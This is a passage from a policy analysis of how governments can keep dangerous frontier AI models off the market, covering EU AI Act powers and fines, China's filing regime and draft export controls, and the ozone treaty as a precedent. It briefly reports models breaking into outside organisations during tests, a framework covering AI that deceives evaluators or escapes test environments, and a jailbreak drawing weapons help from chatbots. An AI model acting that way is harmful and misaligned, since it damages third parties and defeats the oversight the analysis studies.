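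The Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the case. A developer that broke such a promise would risk a fine, whereas Anthropic could, without anyone's consent, rewrite its pledge to pause.

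The European Commission can examine a model more closely than the voluntary American review allows. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows access to the weights, the hosting infrastructure and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, which helps to keep the test questions secret.

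The same regulation contains the nearest thing in EU law to a ban before release. In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act covers, and the Commission must make a preliminary finding that the developer has probably infringed the act. Danger alone is not enough, although a developer that planned to release a very dangerous model without safeguards would probably be in breach of its duty to reduce the risk.

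The interim power has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A developer might challenge it in court. The Commission based the regulation on two provisions that let it write procedures for evaluations and fines, and neither mentions keeping a model off the market.

### What a recall can reach

In EU product law, withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also reaches copies that customers already have. The difference hardly matters for a hosted model, because the developer can switch off access for every European customer. The definition in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, an online copy of the act, covers any commercial supply on the EU market, paid or free, so a developer can't avoid the rules by giving the model away.

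Some customers run a licensed model on their own machines. The developer can tell them to delete it and can stop providing updates, but it relies on them to cooperate. If the weights have been published, the developer can only take down its own files and ask other sites to do the same.

The Commission's powers under Article 93 apply only to providers, so it cannot use them against a company that only runs a downloaded copy. Under its 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute. For open-weight models, the interim power to stop a release is therefore much more useful than the power to recall a model.

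### What the Code of Practice adds

The act states its duties in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out a procedure for meeting them. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter defines levels of risk in advance, tests its model against them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for error.

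The Code also permits a signatory to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, the signatory must take appropriate measures, such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model, or adding safeguards and reassessing the risk. Because the rule covers development and use, a signatory cannot satisfy it merely by keeping a dangerous model in-house.

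This comes close to the promise that Anthropic gave up in February 2026, and it has the same weakness. The developer chooses the levels of risk and decides whether its model has reached them. It sends the AI Office a report on the model around the time of release, but it doesn't have to wait for a reply. Unlike under Anthropic's promise, the Commission can test the model afterwards and dispute the developer's judgment.

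*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

Meta still has the same legal duties and faces the same fines. It must show by other adequate means that it complies, and Christoph notes that the Commission has told non-signatories to expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. Signing therefore makes supervision easier, and it might reduce a penalty because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. A developer outside the Code also has not promised to stop when it finds the risk unacceptable, so the Commission would have to rely on the act's broader duty to reduce risk.

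### Why the limit came late and covered only part of the problem

EU legislators gave developers time to prepare, and in 2026 they extended some of the deadlines through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models released from 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's powers over developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
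| Duties for general-purpose models released earlier | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

From August 2025 to August 2026, developers of new models had duties that the European Commission could not enforce. The AI Office held technical discussions with them instead. The Commission still calls these discussions its "first tool of choice" and planned to use its formal powers only where they were not enough. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to its partners in April 2026, and later Fable 5 to the public, before the Commission had the power to fine it for breaking the model rules.

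The extra period for older models is probably less serious, because a model from before August 2025 is now well behind the frontier and its developer has usually replaced it with one that the rules already cover.

The Omnibus did not change the rules for frontier models. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which cover uses such as recruitment, credit and medical devices. But it gave the AI Office more to supervise, including AI systems built by the company that made the underlying model. Christoph warns that this will stretch an office that already has too few staff.

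The case for delay rested largely on competitiveness. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were holding European companies back in global competition. The Commission refused. MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, also opposed a delay that September, though she stressed that technical standards had to be ready.

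The standards were late, and in November the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. It said that consultations during 2025 had revealed problems in putting the act into practice. This is a fair reason to postpone rules that companies can't yet follow. It applies much less to frontier models, because the Code of Practice already set out how their developers could comply.

More than 100 civil society groups opposed the Omnibus as a retreat from protecting people's rights. Companies that had prepared on time gained nothing from doing so, so businesses have a reason to lobby instead of preparing for the next deadline.

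The act does not favour American and Chinese developers in the EU market, because they must follow the same model rules when they sell there. This also weakens the argument about foreign rivals. Compliance may still burden Mistral more than Google, which can spread the cost over far more revenue. Virkkunen has since used competition as an argument for supervision, warning in an interview carried in Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) that companies under competitive pressure might release products they had not tested enough.

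### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but journalists had reported the requests by the 26th. The AI Office sent one set to developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission wanted to know how these developers stopped people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. In another set, the AI Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

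It is not entirely clear how binding these requests were. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information." Mondaq explains that a company need not answer a simple request under some other parts of the act. But under Article 91, a model's provider "shall supply" what the Commission asks for, and Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that does not. Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request before imposing a fine.

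By October the inquiry had turned to the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into outside organisations during tests. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The Commission also sent requests to several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

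The Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. With so little information, the Commission would struggle to decide quickly whether to withdraw a model.

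It is also uncertain whether the act applies to these incidents, a question the inquiry raises according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the act excludes research, development and prototyping before a model reaches the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this exclusion places testing outside the act.

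The Commission can reasonably reply that legislators evidently meant some duties to begin before release, because developers must notify it about a model while they are still building it. A developer could also hardly claim the exclusion for a model it was already selling when the incident happened. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites a passage in the act's preamble that exempts some models used only for internal processes, but not models with systemic risk, which suggests the rules cover at least some internal use. Only a court can settle how much, and until one does, the Commission may supervise models least during the most dangerous period of their development.

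The AI Office is small for this work. Before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Christoph cites a recommendation that the EU raise the number of staff supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030. Outside experts can help with evaluations, but few people can test a frontier model and have no ties to its developer.

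The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on large online platforms, suggests that penalties will be slow. inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht* counts more than a dozen proceedings since 2023 but fines against only three companies, AliExpress, Temu and X. The Commission says its decisions have to survive in court, and that it wants better services more than fines. It dropped one case against Meta after the company promised changes. This approach is better suited to problems like a badly designed complaint form than to a model that can break into a hospital's network. By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no fines or withdrawals under the model rules.

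The EU can act more directly when it bans a specific use. Since 2 December, nobody may place AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual images on the EU market, and The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that a company can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide turnover. Legislators could define that harm in advance, but they have not defined a level of hacking or biological capability at which a developer must keep its model off the market.

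### Eleven days' sales

The maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models is 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $70 billion, the figure *Axios* reported for OpenAI, 3% is $2.1 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. The AI Kill Switch Act's maximum of $20 million a day would take 105 days to reach the same sum.

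Because the fine is a percentage of turnover, larger companies can be fined more. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. A company with turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30% of that.

Rapid growth still weakens the penalty. The Commission calculates the fine from the previous financial year's revenue, so a company whose revenue has since tripled would pay at most about four days of current sales. If a developer puts the chance of the maximum fine at one in ten, the expected penalty is about one day's sales, and few would delay a flagship model by a month to avoid that.

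Losing the European market would cost the company much more than the maximum fine. If EU customers provide a fifth of the $70 billion, withdrawing every model from the EU would cost $14 billion a year, nearly seven times as much. Most withdrawals would cost less, because the Commission would target one model and customers could move to another from the same developer.

These figures also show why a developer might be tempted to defy a withdrawal. If it kept half its European revenue after paying to run its models, it would earn $7 billion in a year of defiance and pay a $2.1 billion fine. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which could add up while a breach continued, but it sets no rate for them. The Commission could perhaps treat continued defiance as a new infringement and fine the company again.

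Open defiance is nevertheless unlikely. A large developer has offices, staff and contracts in Europe, and banks and public bodies would be reluctant to keep using a model that the Commission had told the developer to withdraw. The developer could therefore lose access to the market even if the fine were modest. This pressure is weak against a foreign laboratory that publishes its model weights and sells almost nothing in Europe.

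### Models that developers keep out of Europe

Developers have also chosen to release models late in the EU or not at all. Google launched its Bard chatbot there in July 2023, about two months after opening it to most of the world. OpenAI's video generator Sora reached the EU in early 2025, more than two months after its American launch. In 2024 Meta announced that it would withhold its next models that handle images as well as text from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its 2025 licence for Llama 4 excluded companies based in the EU.

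These cases are weak evidence about the AI Act's model rules, because the Commission could not yet enforce those rules and the main obstacle for Bard and for Meta's 2024 models was privacy law. But they show that a developer can use access to its products to bargain. If no rival offers anything comparable, European companies that want the model will press the Commission to relax its rules. A developer that stays out mostly hurts itself if a rival is ready to sell to those companies.

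Withholding a model from European customers denies it to the people defending European networks, while attackers elsewhere can still use it against those networks. This makes restrictions especially awkward for cyber defence. Pisonero Hernández reports that Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos. A strict ban on such models could have left the agency worse prepared.

A withdrawal under Article 93 applies only to the EU market, so the developer may keep selling the same model in the United States or India. The act's indirect influence is probably stronger, because training is expensive and developers seldom build a separate frontier model for Europe. The tests and security measures they adopt for the Commission thus tend to protect the version they sell everywhere. However, developers can cheaply vary filters by country, just as Anthropic sells one underlying model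 as both Fable and Mythos. The rules are likely to change how developers test and guard their models worldwide, but much less likely to stop a release outside Europe.

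## China's approval before public release

In China, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public must assess its security and file it with the regulator. In practice, the first providers waited for approval, which the European Union does not require before a release. The rule covers both Chinese and foreign services, and officials can suspend a service that breaks it. But officials designed the rule mainly to control the AI content that reaches the public, so it has much less effect on hacking or weapons.

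### From assessment to filing

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services in July 2023, extending an older system. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview from the law firm Han Kun, starts with the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. Those rules already required security assessments and filings from services able to sway public opinion.

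The 2023 Measures use the same trigger. Article 17, in the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization." The Measures do not define the phrase, but a chatbot open to everyone is the obvious case. Its provider goes through these steps:

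1. It assesses the service. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out what to check in the training data, the model and the safeguards.
2. It submits the results and files the service through the local cyberspace office.
3. Once the filing is complete, the CAC adds the service to its public list. An app that only calls a model already on the list goes through a separate local registration.
4. After launch, it must stop illegal output, correct the model and report the problem. Inspectors can ask it to explain its training data and algorithms.

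Article 17 does not require that filing come before launch. In the ChinaTalk podcast episode *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says that in practice companies held models back for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote the rules and worked through the first approvals. He considers those approvals essentially licences and says they have since become more like registration, though the testing still takes many hours of staff time.

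The Measures set no deadline for the CAC's answer, and no clause lets a provider launch without one. In 2023, a provider that had received no answer was evidently expected to wait.

A provider that breaks the Measures faces penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can issue a warning or order a correction, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. If a service based abroad doesn't comply, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures," which would include blocking it.

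### Filings and enforcement

By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed national filing and 435 apps had registered locally, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Providers completed 446 of those filings in 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records 48 more filings in January and February, and a later Digital Policy Alert entry records 72 in March and April. That brings the total to 868 filed services by the end of April 2026. These totals exclude refusals, so they can't show how many services the CAC turned away or how much providers changed to gain approval.

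Enforcement mostly concerns content. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin, reports that in the first phase of a campaign against misuse of AI, the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information. The product total covers any kind of violation, so some of those products may have lacked a filing. The bulletin also reports that in January a court heard the appeal in China's first criminal case against an AI service provider over pornographic content. In February the CAC acted against false AI-generated information that carried no AI label.

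Separate rules on human-like AI services, which imitate a person in conversation, took effect in July 2026. Shortly before, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom humanlike agents. Two of China's largest developers were ready to give up a product feature before anyone had penalised them, which suggests they take the regulator seriously.

### What the tests look for

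The official text, SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), has chapters on training data, the model and safety measures, and an appendix on the main risks in training data and generated content. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance vendor, the standard specifies 31 categories of risk, a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, a list of at least 10,000 keywords and a 5% threshold for contaminated training data.

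The standard grew out of a 2024 technical document. That document lists more than 30 risks, including algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, according to *Translation Snapshot* from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Sheehan says companies spend the overwhelming majority of their testing time on political and social content.

The standard is formally a recommendation, but it supports the filing process, so a provider that ignored it would probably struggle to file. In a note to its translation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, CSET questions how far officials can enforce the stricter parts when competition is so intense and developers replace their models so quickly.

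Article 4 of the Measures prohibits content that endangers national security or advocates terrorism, which presumably includes bomb-making instructions. But the Measures do not require providers to find out what their models could do for a skilled attacker who got past the filters. The filters have also been weak at times. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* describes testers who used a simple jailbreak to get weapons-related help from DeepSeek and Alibaba models.

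China's guidance has advanced further than its binding rules. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that after issuing its rules on generative AI, the CAC relied on annual updates to a framework from TC260, a technical standards committee, rather than rushing to issue new binding law. The 2025 edition introduced principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Version 3.0 (September 2026) covers AI that improves itself, deceives its evaluators or escapes from an isolated test environment. It still sets no mandatory thresholds for the most powerful models, as Antipov (2026) points out in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*.

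In July 2026, officials were building a national safety benchmark, which *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) links to data leaks and hallucinations. A May policy on AI agents came closer to addressing dangerous capabilities. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that the policy treats "operational loss of control" as a security risk and requires developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. Officials are also drafting a mandatory standard for agents. In November, AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of press reports, described plans for broader standards but gave no date or threshold.

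The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 releases by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and 15 September 2026 and found published safety results for 31 of them, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine releases had results by launch, and Antipov adds that the launch documents for just three of those nine covered cyber or biological capabilities. Companies may have tested more in private, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers. But if Chinese law required safety tests before release, developers would probably have published more of them.

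### Models outside the gate

Article 2 exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore use an unfiled model for its own coding and research, however capable the model is, and can sell a service only to users abroad. Selling to the Chinese public through an API, the interface that other companies' software calls, still counts as providing a service.

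The Measures contain no rule on publishing weights, so developers can distribute them anywhere. A company that downloads an open-weight model and builds a public chatbot on it in China becomes a provider with its own duties. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* explains that many leading Chinese labs upload their models to Hugging Face, which China blocks, and that researchers can test them there without the keyword filters of the public services. China's system therefore controls public services, which a developer can withdraw, but mostly doesn't restrict the release of weights, which is irreversible.

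The gap became more pressing in July 2026, when Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and planned to publish its weights soon after. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, the hosts ask whether Beijing has any way to catch a dangerous model before its developer publishes the weights. Days after the launch, Xi Jinping endorsed open source in a speech in Shanghai. Beijing has a strategic reason to keep weights open, because roughly 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face build on Chinese ones, according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Trivium thinks a major security incident could lead Beijing to reconsider.

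### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed to add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's export control list. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that a company would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a large model that meets any of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
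- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

(The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the last two as applying to models trained on "important data," which regulators define as data whose leak could threaten national security or public safety.)

No Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of that threshold. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had passed the second threshold.

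A commerce ministry spokesperson defended the draft by citing the risk that hostile groups would use the technology to attack critical infrastructure. ChinaTalk interprets the controls on frontier models mainly as protection for intellectual property. The third condition supports that interpretation, since a model could need a licence because it is among the safest in the world. The draft also restricts only exports, so it would not stop a developer from deploying a dangerous model inside China.

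The draft rules would probably stop few open-weight releases. They exempt technology that is already public, and the government promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports that involve open-source AI. An automatic licence would give officials a record of a release but no chance to refuse it. The exemption for public technology also gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Since 16 October, however, exporters have had to register any transfer of the listed technologies, which gives the government better information for deciding what to restrict.

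The draft is almost the reverse of the American order against Anthropic in June, which stopped people from using a hosted model. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the Chinese controls would not cover access through APIs, websites and apps. The consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not seem to have issued final rules by early December.

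### Whether China shows that approval and competition can coexist

China's experience is evidence against the claim that any approval requirement cripples an AI industry. Its developers lost up to half a year in 2023, while they were trying to answer ChatGPT, and they still produced models that worry American competitors three years later. Every provider in the Chinese market also needs the same approval, and foreign services can't undercut those that comply. In the two-developer game, this removes most of the reward for going first, at least within China.

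We can learn much less from this evidence about a limit on capability. To pass the content tests, a developer can filter its training data, teach the model to refuse some questions and add keyword filters. This takes staff time, but the model can still write code or do research as well as before. A limit on hacking ability would withhold something that customers pay for, as Anthropic and OpenAI found with Mythos and Astra. To be worth much, it would also have to cover published weights and internal use, and Chinese developers have never had to compete under a limit like that.

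The CAC's existing local offices, filing procedure, testing standard and power to suspend services might carry over, and Sheehan thinks China could handle the threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks about as smoothly as any country can. A co-founder of the developer Zhipu has predicted a Chinese equivalent of Mythos before the end of 2026, so China may soon have to decide who gets access to such a model. ChinaTalk's written analysis, *China's Mythos Moment*, considers three outcomes: the model is released with little intervention, ministries and trusted companies get access first, or the model never leaves the laboratories and ministries.

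### Whether Western limits would hand China the lead

David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts," according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Dario Amodei favours slowing down but accepts part of this argument. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his view that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead.

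The argument is stronger against a limit on development than against a limit on release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American labs, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them. Chinese labs distil American models and copy methods that American developers have already proven, so they have less to copy if US labs hold back their models.

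Suppose American labs are six months ahead and all of them start releasing their models three months later than they do now, while research continues at the same pace. If Chinese progress does not depend on American releases, the best public Chinese model will be three months behind the best public American one, but the gap between the labs will still be six months. If Chinese progress depends entirely on those releases, Chinese labs will also be delayed by three months, so the public gap will stay at six months and the gap between the labs will grow to nine.

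The truth is probably in between, because Chinese labs also learn from published research, staff gossip and espionage, which a delay in release doesn't stop. The benefit also depends on all the leading American labs waiting, since Chinese labs can learn from any that don't.

Some replies to Sacks understate the cost of a deployment limit. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that testing for dangerous capabilities might cost a developer $25 million, about a thousandth of the cost of training a model like GPT-6. That is a good answer to complaints about testing, but a deployment limit also delays releases. OpenAI reportedly earns about $192 million in revenue a day, so if a delay reduced its sales by 5% for a month, it would lose $288 million, more than eleven times the estimated cost of testing.

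Even so, Chinese companies would not necessarily win the sales that American companies lost, and winning them would not provide the chips that Chinese companies lack. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power as China, and that China's six leading AI companies together have about a tenth of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Western limits would not cover Chinese open-weight models, and Beijing shows little interest in delaying releases too. The state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit," and Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China says China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem. A Western limit on release would therefore only give defenders more time, as the restrictions on Mythos and Astra did.

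Advocates of the race argument seldom specify how large a lead would be enough. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and none of them had a clear answer. Without such a figure, the argument rules out a two-week safety review as well as a two-year moratorium, however large the lead becomes.

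## Limits agreed between states: the ozone treaty and the proposals for AI

The laws and orders described so far each apply within one jurisdiction, so a developer that obeys them can fall behind a rival elsewhere. States could address this by agreeing to shared limits in a treaty. The strongest precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which competing countries stopped making nearly all the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Proposals for AI range from a ban on large training runs to a hotline between Washington and Beijing.

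### How the Montreal Protocol works

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. CFCs drift into the stratosphere and break down the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. A country that gave them up alone would pay the whole cost of switching, share the benefit with everyone else, and risk losing customers to foreign producers.

The protocol reduced that risk by taking effect only after at least eleven parties, together accounting for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it. A government that ratified early took on no duties until countries making up most of the market had also ratified. The treaty entered into force on 1 January 1989.

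Members also restricted trade with non-members. They stopped importing CFCs from them in 1990 and exporting CFCs to them in 1993, and later banned imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. They considered extending the ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards, but decided this was impractical. Non-members that could show they were meeting the limits were exempt from the bans.

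Developing countries that used little of the chemicals got ten extra years to comply. From 1990, richer members paid into a Multilateral Fund that covered these countries' agreed extra costs of complying. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined, and both had joined by 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion in funding.

The first schedule would only have halved the richer countries' use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. A large majority can tighten the schedule for a chemical the protocol already covers, and the change binds every party without a new ratification. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which each state must ratify.

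When a country misses a target, a committee of ten parties looks at the reasons. It can recommend help, a warning or the loss of treaty privileges. Russia announced in 1995 that it could not meet the 1996 deadline. The other parties restricted its exports of ozone-depleting chemicals, donors paid to close its plants, and Russia ended production of CFCs in 2000.

### A breach that showed up in the air

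Every member of the United Nations has joined the ozone treaty, and the parties have phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covers. The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

The protocol has also survived a serious breach. Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, since 2006. Montzka and colleagues found in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that the amount in the air had been falling only half as fast since 2012 as before. Their measurements implied new emissions of about 13,000 tonnes a year, a rise of roughly a quarter.

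The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found foam makers in China that admitted using the gas. Rigby and colleagues (2019) used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities inspected factories and shut down illegal production. Between 2018 and 2019 global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, back to roughly their level before the breach.

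The parties never had to impose trade sanctions on China. Instruments in other countries could detect the gas without China's permission because the wind carried it to them. But the extra emissions went undiscovered for about six years. A delay that long would make an AI treaty useless, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months.

### Why it paid to join

No court can force a sovereign state to join a treaty or to stay in one. The economist Scott Barrett concludes in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that a treaty must be "self-enforcing", meaning that each state does better by joining and complying than by staying out, given what the others do. In Barrett's models, treaties without this incentive tend to have either few members or many members with only minor obligations.

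He argues that the trade measures provided the incentive to join. In a simple example with invented numbers, ten equal countries consider a treaty that bans trade between members and outsiders. Controls cost each member 3, net of the benefit from its own cuts, and each country loses 1 for every country it can no longer trade with. If seven others have joined, a country loses 7 by staying out. By joining, it would lose only 5, which is 3 for controls and 2 in trade with the two remaining outsiders, so it joins. If only three others have joined, it would lose 3 by staying out and 9 by joining, so it stays out.

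Two outcomes are therefore stable, one in which no country joins and one in which every country does. If the treaty takes effect only once eight countries have ratified it, they pass the tipping point together. The threshold does little without the trade measures. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a similar threshold but no trade bans, and the United States stayed out while Canada withdrew.

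Members must also be willing to enforce the bans, which reduce their own trade too. Barrett argues that leakage gave them a reason to do so. If members had kept buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, production would have moved to those countries and undone the members' own cuts.

How much the trade measures contributed to the treaty's success is hard to judge, because members rarely had to use them. The problem was also easier than the two-developer game, because the United States, the largest consumer, would have gained even by acting alone. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would bring the country about $3.6 trillion in benefits for about $21 billion in costs, and that making the same cuts alone would still have produced about $1.4 trillion in benefits. The trade measures therefore mattered mostly for other countries.

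### How far the comparison extends to AI

A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, train frontier AI models, just as a few companies led CFC production. They depend on specialised chips from even fewer suppliers. A treaty could restrict those chips as the Montreal Protocol restricted CFCs.

The differences mostly make an AI treaty harder:

- Chemical companies had substitutes within reach, and someone buying a refrigerator hardly noticed the change. A developer has no harmless substitute for a model's hacking ability that customers would value as much.
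- CFCs had little military value. *The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?** quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins," and a state that believes this will demand far more certainty before it holds back.
- A factory has to make every tonne of CFC-11, but anyone can copy a model's weights in hours, and customs officers cannot stop a file.
- CFCs eventually reach the atmosphere, while a developer can use a model internally without leaving any public trace.

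Even the threshold for the treaty to take effect would need changing. If an AI treaty took effect once its members held two thirds of the world's computing power, the United States and a few allies might meet that condition without China, so the treaty would have to name both countries as required members.

The ozone treaty's trade measures transfer to AI even less well. In Barrett's argument, a country escapes the trade bans by joining the treaty. The United States already restricts chip sales to China because of their rivalry, and Amodei wants it to pursue cooperation on safety while "holding the line on export controls." If the controls stay in place whatever China does, they give China no reason to join an agreement.

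They could still help by protecting the American lead, which Amodei thinks limits how far democracies can slow down. A country with fewer chips could also hide less. But a treaty that gave countries chips in return for restraint would give up some of this advantage, so Washington would have to choose between offering chips as a reward and withholding them to stay ahead.

Access to American chips is also losing value as a reward. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported "a paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, as China builds its own supply (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Threats would also carry risks for the United States. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out that Beijing could retaliate by restricting rare earths,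 and that American data centres rely on many Chinese components.

### What an inspector could see

States could agree to limit the training of dangerous models or only their deployment. A limit on training prevents every kind of deployment, because the model is never made. But it has to rely on something measurable in advance, such as computing power, because nobody can test a model before it exists. A limit on deployment can be based on what a finished model does, though by then somebody has the weights.

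| Activity limited | What outsiders can observe | What requires access | What a state can do after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Chip purchases, big data centres and their power use | Whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one | Stop the run, if inspectors find it in time |
| Internal use | Almost nothing | Logs, staff interviews and records of computing time | Stop the use, but not undo the research it has helped with |
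| Access for selected partners | Leaks, or reports from the partners | Contracts and access records | Switch off access |
| A public service | The service itself, which anyone with an account can test | Which model and safeguards are behind it | Switch off the service |
| Publishing weights | The files, which anyone can download and test | Plans to publish | Very little, because copies remain |

A ban on offering certain models to the public would be the easiest to verify, because Chinese and American officials could each test the other country's services with an ordinary account.

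*The New Indian Express* gives a precedent for banning only what others can see. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them. It did not cover underground tests, which both superpowers continued for decades. Similarly, a treaty on the public release of AI models would not restrict internal use, and a state seeking a military advantage would want to keep its best models internal anyway. The treaty would still delay criminals' access to dangerous capabilities if it also covered published weights.

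### MIRI's draft agreement

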